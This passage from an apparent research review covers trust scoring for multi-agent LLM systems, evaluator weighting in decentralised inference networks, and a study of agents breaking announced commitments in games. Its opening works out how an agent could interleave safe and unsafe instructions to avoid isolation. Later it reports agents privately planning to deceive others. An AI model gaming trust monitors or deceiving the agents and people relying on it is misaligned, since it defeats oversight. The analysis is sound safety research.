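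An agent that planned ahead could remain in the team. If it sends k safe instructions for each unsafe one, its trust approaches k/(k + Ψ), which is above 0.3 as long as k is more than about 0.43 × Ψ. With Ψ at 10, five safe instructions for each unsafe one are enough. As with the con-man, a heavier fixed penalty makes the cycle longer but does not end it. A long safe record would also protect the agent. After 100 safe instructions, it could send 23 unsafe ones in a row and still keep its trust above 0.3. The screening and the jury would still block the instructions they recognised as harmful, so the main danger is from harmful instructions they miss.

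Even without such planning, isolation can take a long time. In one run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the agent stayed in the team until turn 69. Its replacement, in effect the same agent with a clean record, soon had a trust score of about 0.95. Replacing the agent solves the problem if the fault was in its memory, but a fault in the language model itself would carry over.

### Testing a rule on a fixed list of attacks

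Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, simulated a network that pays people to run language models. Five small scoring models, called evaluators, rate the answers from 0 to 10, with three of them rating each answer. The combined rating helps to determine the payment. One way to combine the ratings is to give each evaluator a trust weight and update it after every answer:

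new weight = old weight × (1 + λ × (0.5 − d))

Here d is the distance between the evaluator's rating and the combined rating, divided by 10, and λ sets the speed of the update. The weight stays between fixed upper and lower limits.

Tian and colleagues tested this rule against four attacks. Malicious evaluators added random noise to their ratings, always rated too high, always rated too low, or occasionally made a large change in a random direction. The table shows how much the average payment changed when 80 per cent of evaluators were malicious.

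| Attack | Plain average | Trust weights | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Always too low | −52.1% | −52.2% | −57.2% |
| Always too high | +39.3% | +39.4% | +44.9% |

The trust weights made almost no difference. Under this rule, an evaluator gains weight whenever its rating is within five points of the combined rating. When there was no attack, even the least typical evaluator was only about two points away on average. All the weights can therefore rise to the upper limit, at which point the weighted average equals a plain average. The least typical evaluator also tended to give higher ratings to worse answers.

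Tian and colleagues point out another weakness in the rule. It judges each evaluator against a combined rating that the weights help to determine. When most evaluators are malicious, agreeing with the others is no sign of honesty. Among other remedies, they suggest occasional tasks with more reliable scoring, similar to the known answers that Abedini and colleagues' operator uses.

A test like this can show that a rule fails. If trust weights give no protection against evaluators that always rate too high, there is no need to try a cleverer attack. Good results are harder to interpret, because an attacker can choose the most damaging of the tested attacks and may know a better one that wasn't tested. The worst result is therefore only a lower bound on the damage a planning attacker could do. This applies even to the occasional large changes that Tian and colleagues call strategic, because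 the evaluator makes them with the same probability in every round, whatever its weight.

Such a minimum can be very misleading. With GPT-5 mini, the warm-up rule held the static attacker to a success rate of 0.02, but the adaptive attacker reached 0.83 against the same rule. A stronger test would give the attacker the trust update and have it search for the best response, as Etesami and colleagues did with the Bellman equation. Tian and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

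### Agents that choose whether to keep their word

In these three studies, the researchers decided how the attackers would misbehave. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did not tell any agent to deceive. They had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Afterwards it rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5 and saw these ratings when planning the next round.

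The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same language model. The average trust rating is in brackets.

| Game | Choice | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Order a cheap or expensive dish when everyone splits the bill | 97% (1.2) | 27% (2.6) | 98% (1.1) |
| El Farol bar | Go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% (2.8) | 37% (3.5) | 99% (1.1) |
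| Tragedy of the commons | Decide how much to fish from a lake that can collapse | 74% (2.2) | 54% (2.3) | 10% (4.3) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer, or hope that someone else will | 29% (2.2) | 62% (1.7) | 66% (1.7) |
| Public goods | Decide how much to pay into a shared pool | 26% (2.1) | 20% (3.2) | 88% (1.6) |
| Weakest link | Choose an effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% (3.7) | 0% (5.0) | 25% (3.7) |

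No model was honest or dishonest in general. Across the 18 combinations of model and game, trust was usually lower where agents broke their word more often, with a correlation of about −0.87. Trust also changed as agents' honesty changed over time. In the public goods game, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round but only 8 per cent in the last, and their average trust rose from 1.0 to 4.2. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents kept breaking at least 90 per cent of their announcements, and their trust stayed close to 1.

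These ratings measure whether agents do what they announce, not how much others benefit from dealing with them. In the diner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. The Llama agents nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned almost 3 each but gave one another the lowest trust ratings of any group. When one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, all five learned to announce the expensive dish and then order it. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4, but they still earned only 2 each.

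Giving other agents low trust ratings did not protect an agent either. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents rated them below 2 on average, yet it earned 0.82 per round while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to Llama treating announcements as commitments. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude agents broke only 14 per cent of their announcements. The payoffs imply that the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish in about half of the rounds, so it must often have done so after the others truthfully announced the expensive one.

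Agents that broke their announcements had often planned to do so. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90 per cent of the breaks already appeared in the agents' private plans. Shi and colleagues caution that these plans are generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

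They are similarly cautious about the decline in broken announcements, which could reflect strategic learning or habits that depend on the wording of the prompts. In reputation models, an opportunist is honest at first and betrays the learner later, but the Claude agents did the reverse in several games. The agents had little reason to build a reputation at the start, since the first-round prompt did not mention later rounds.
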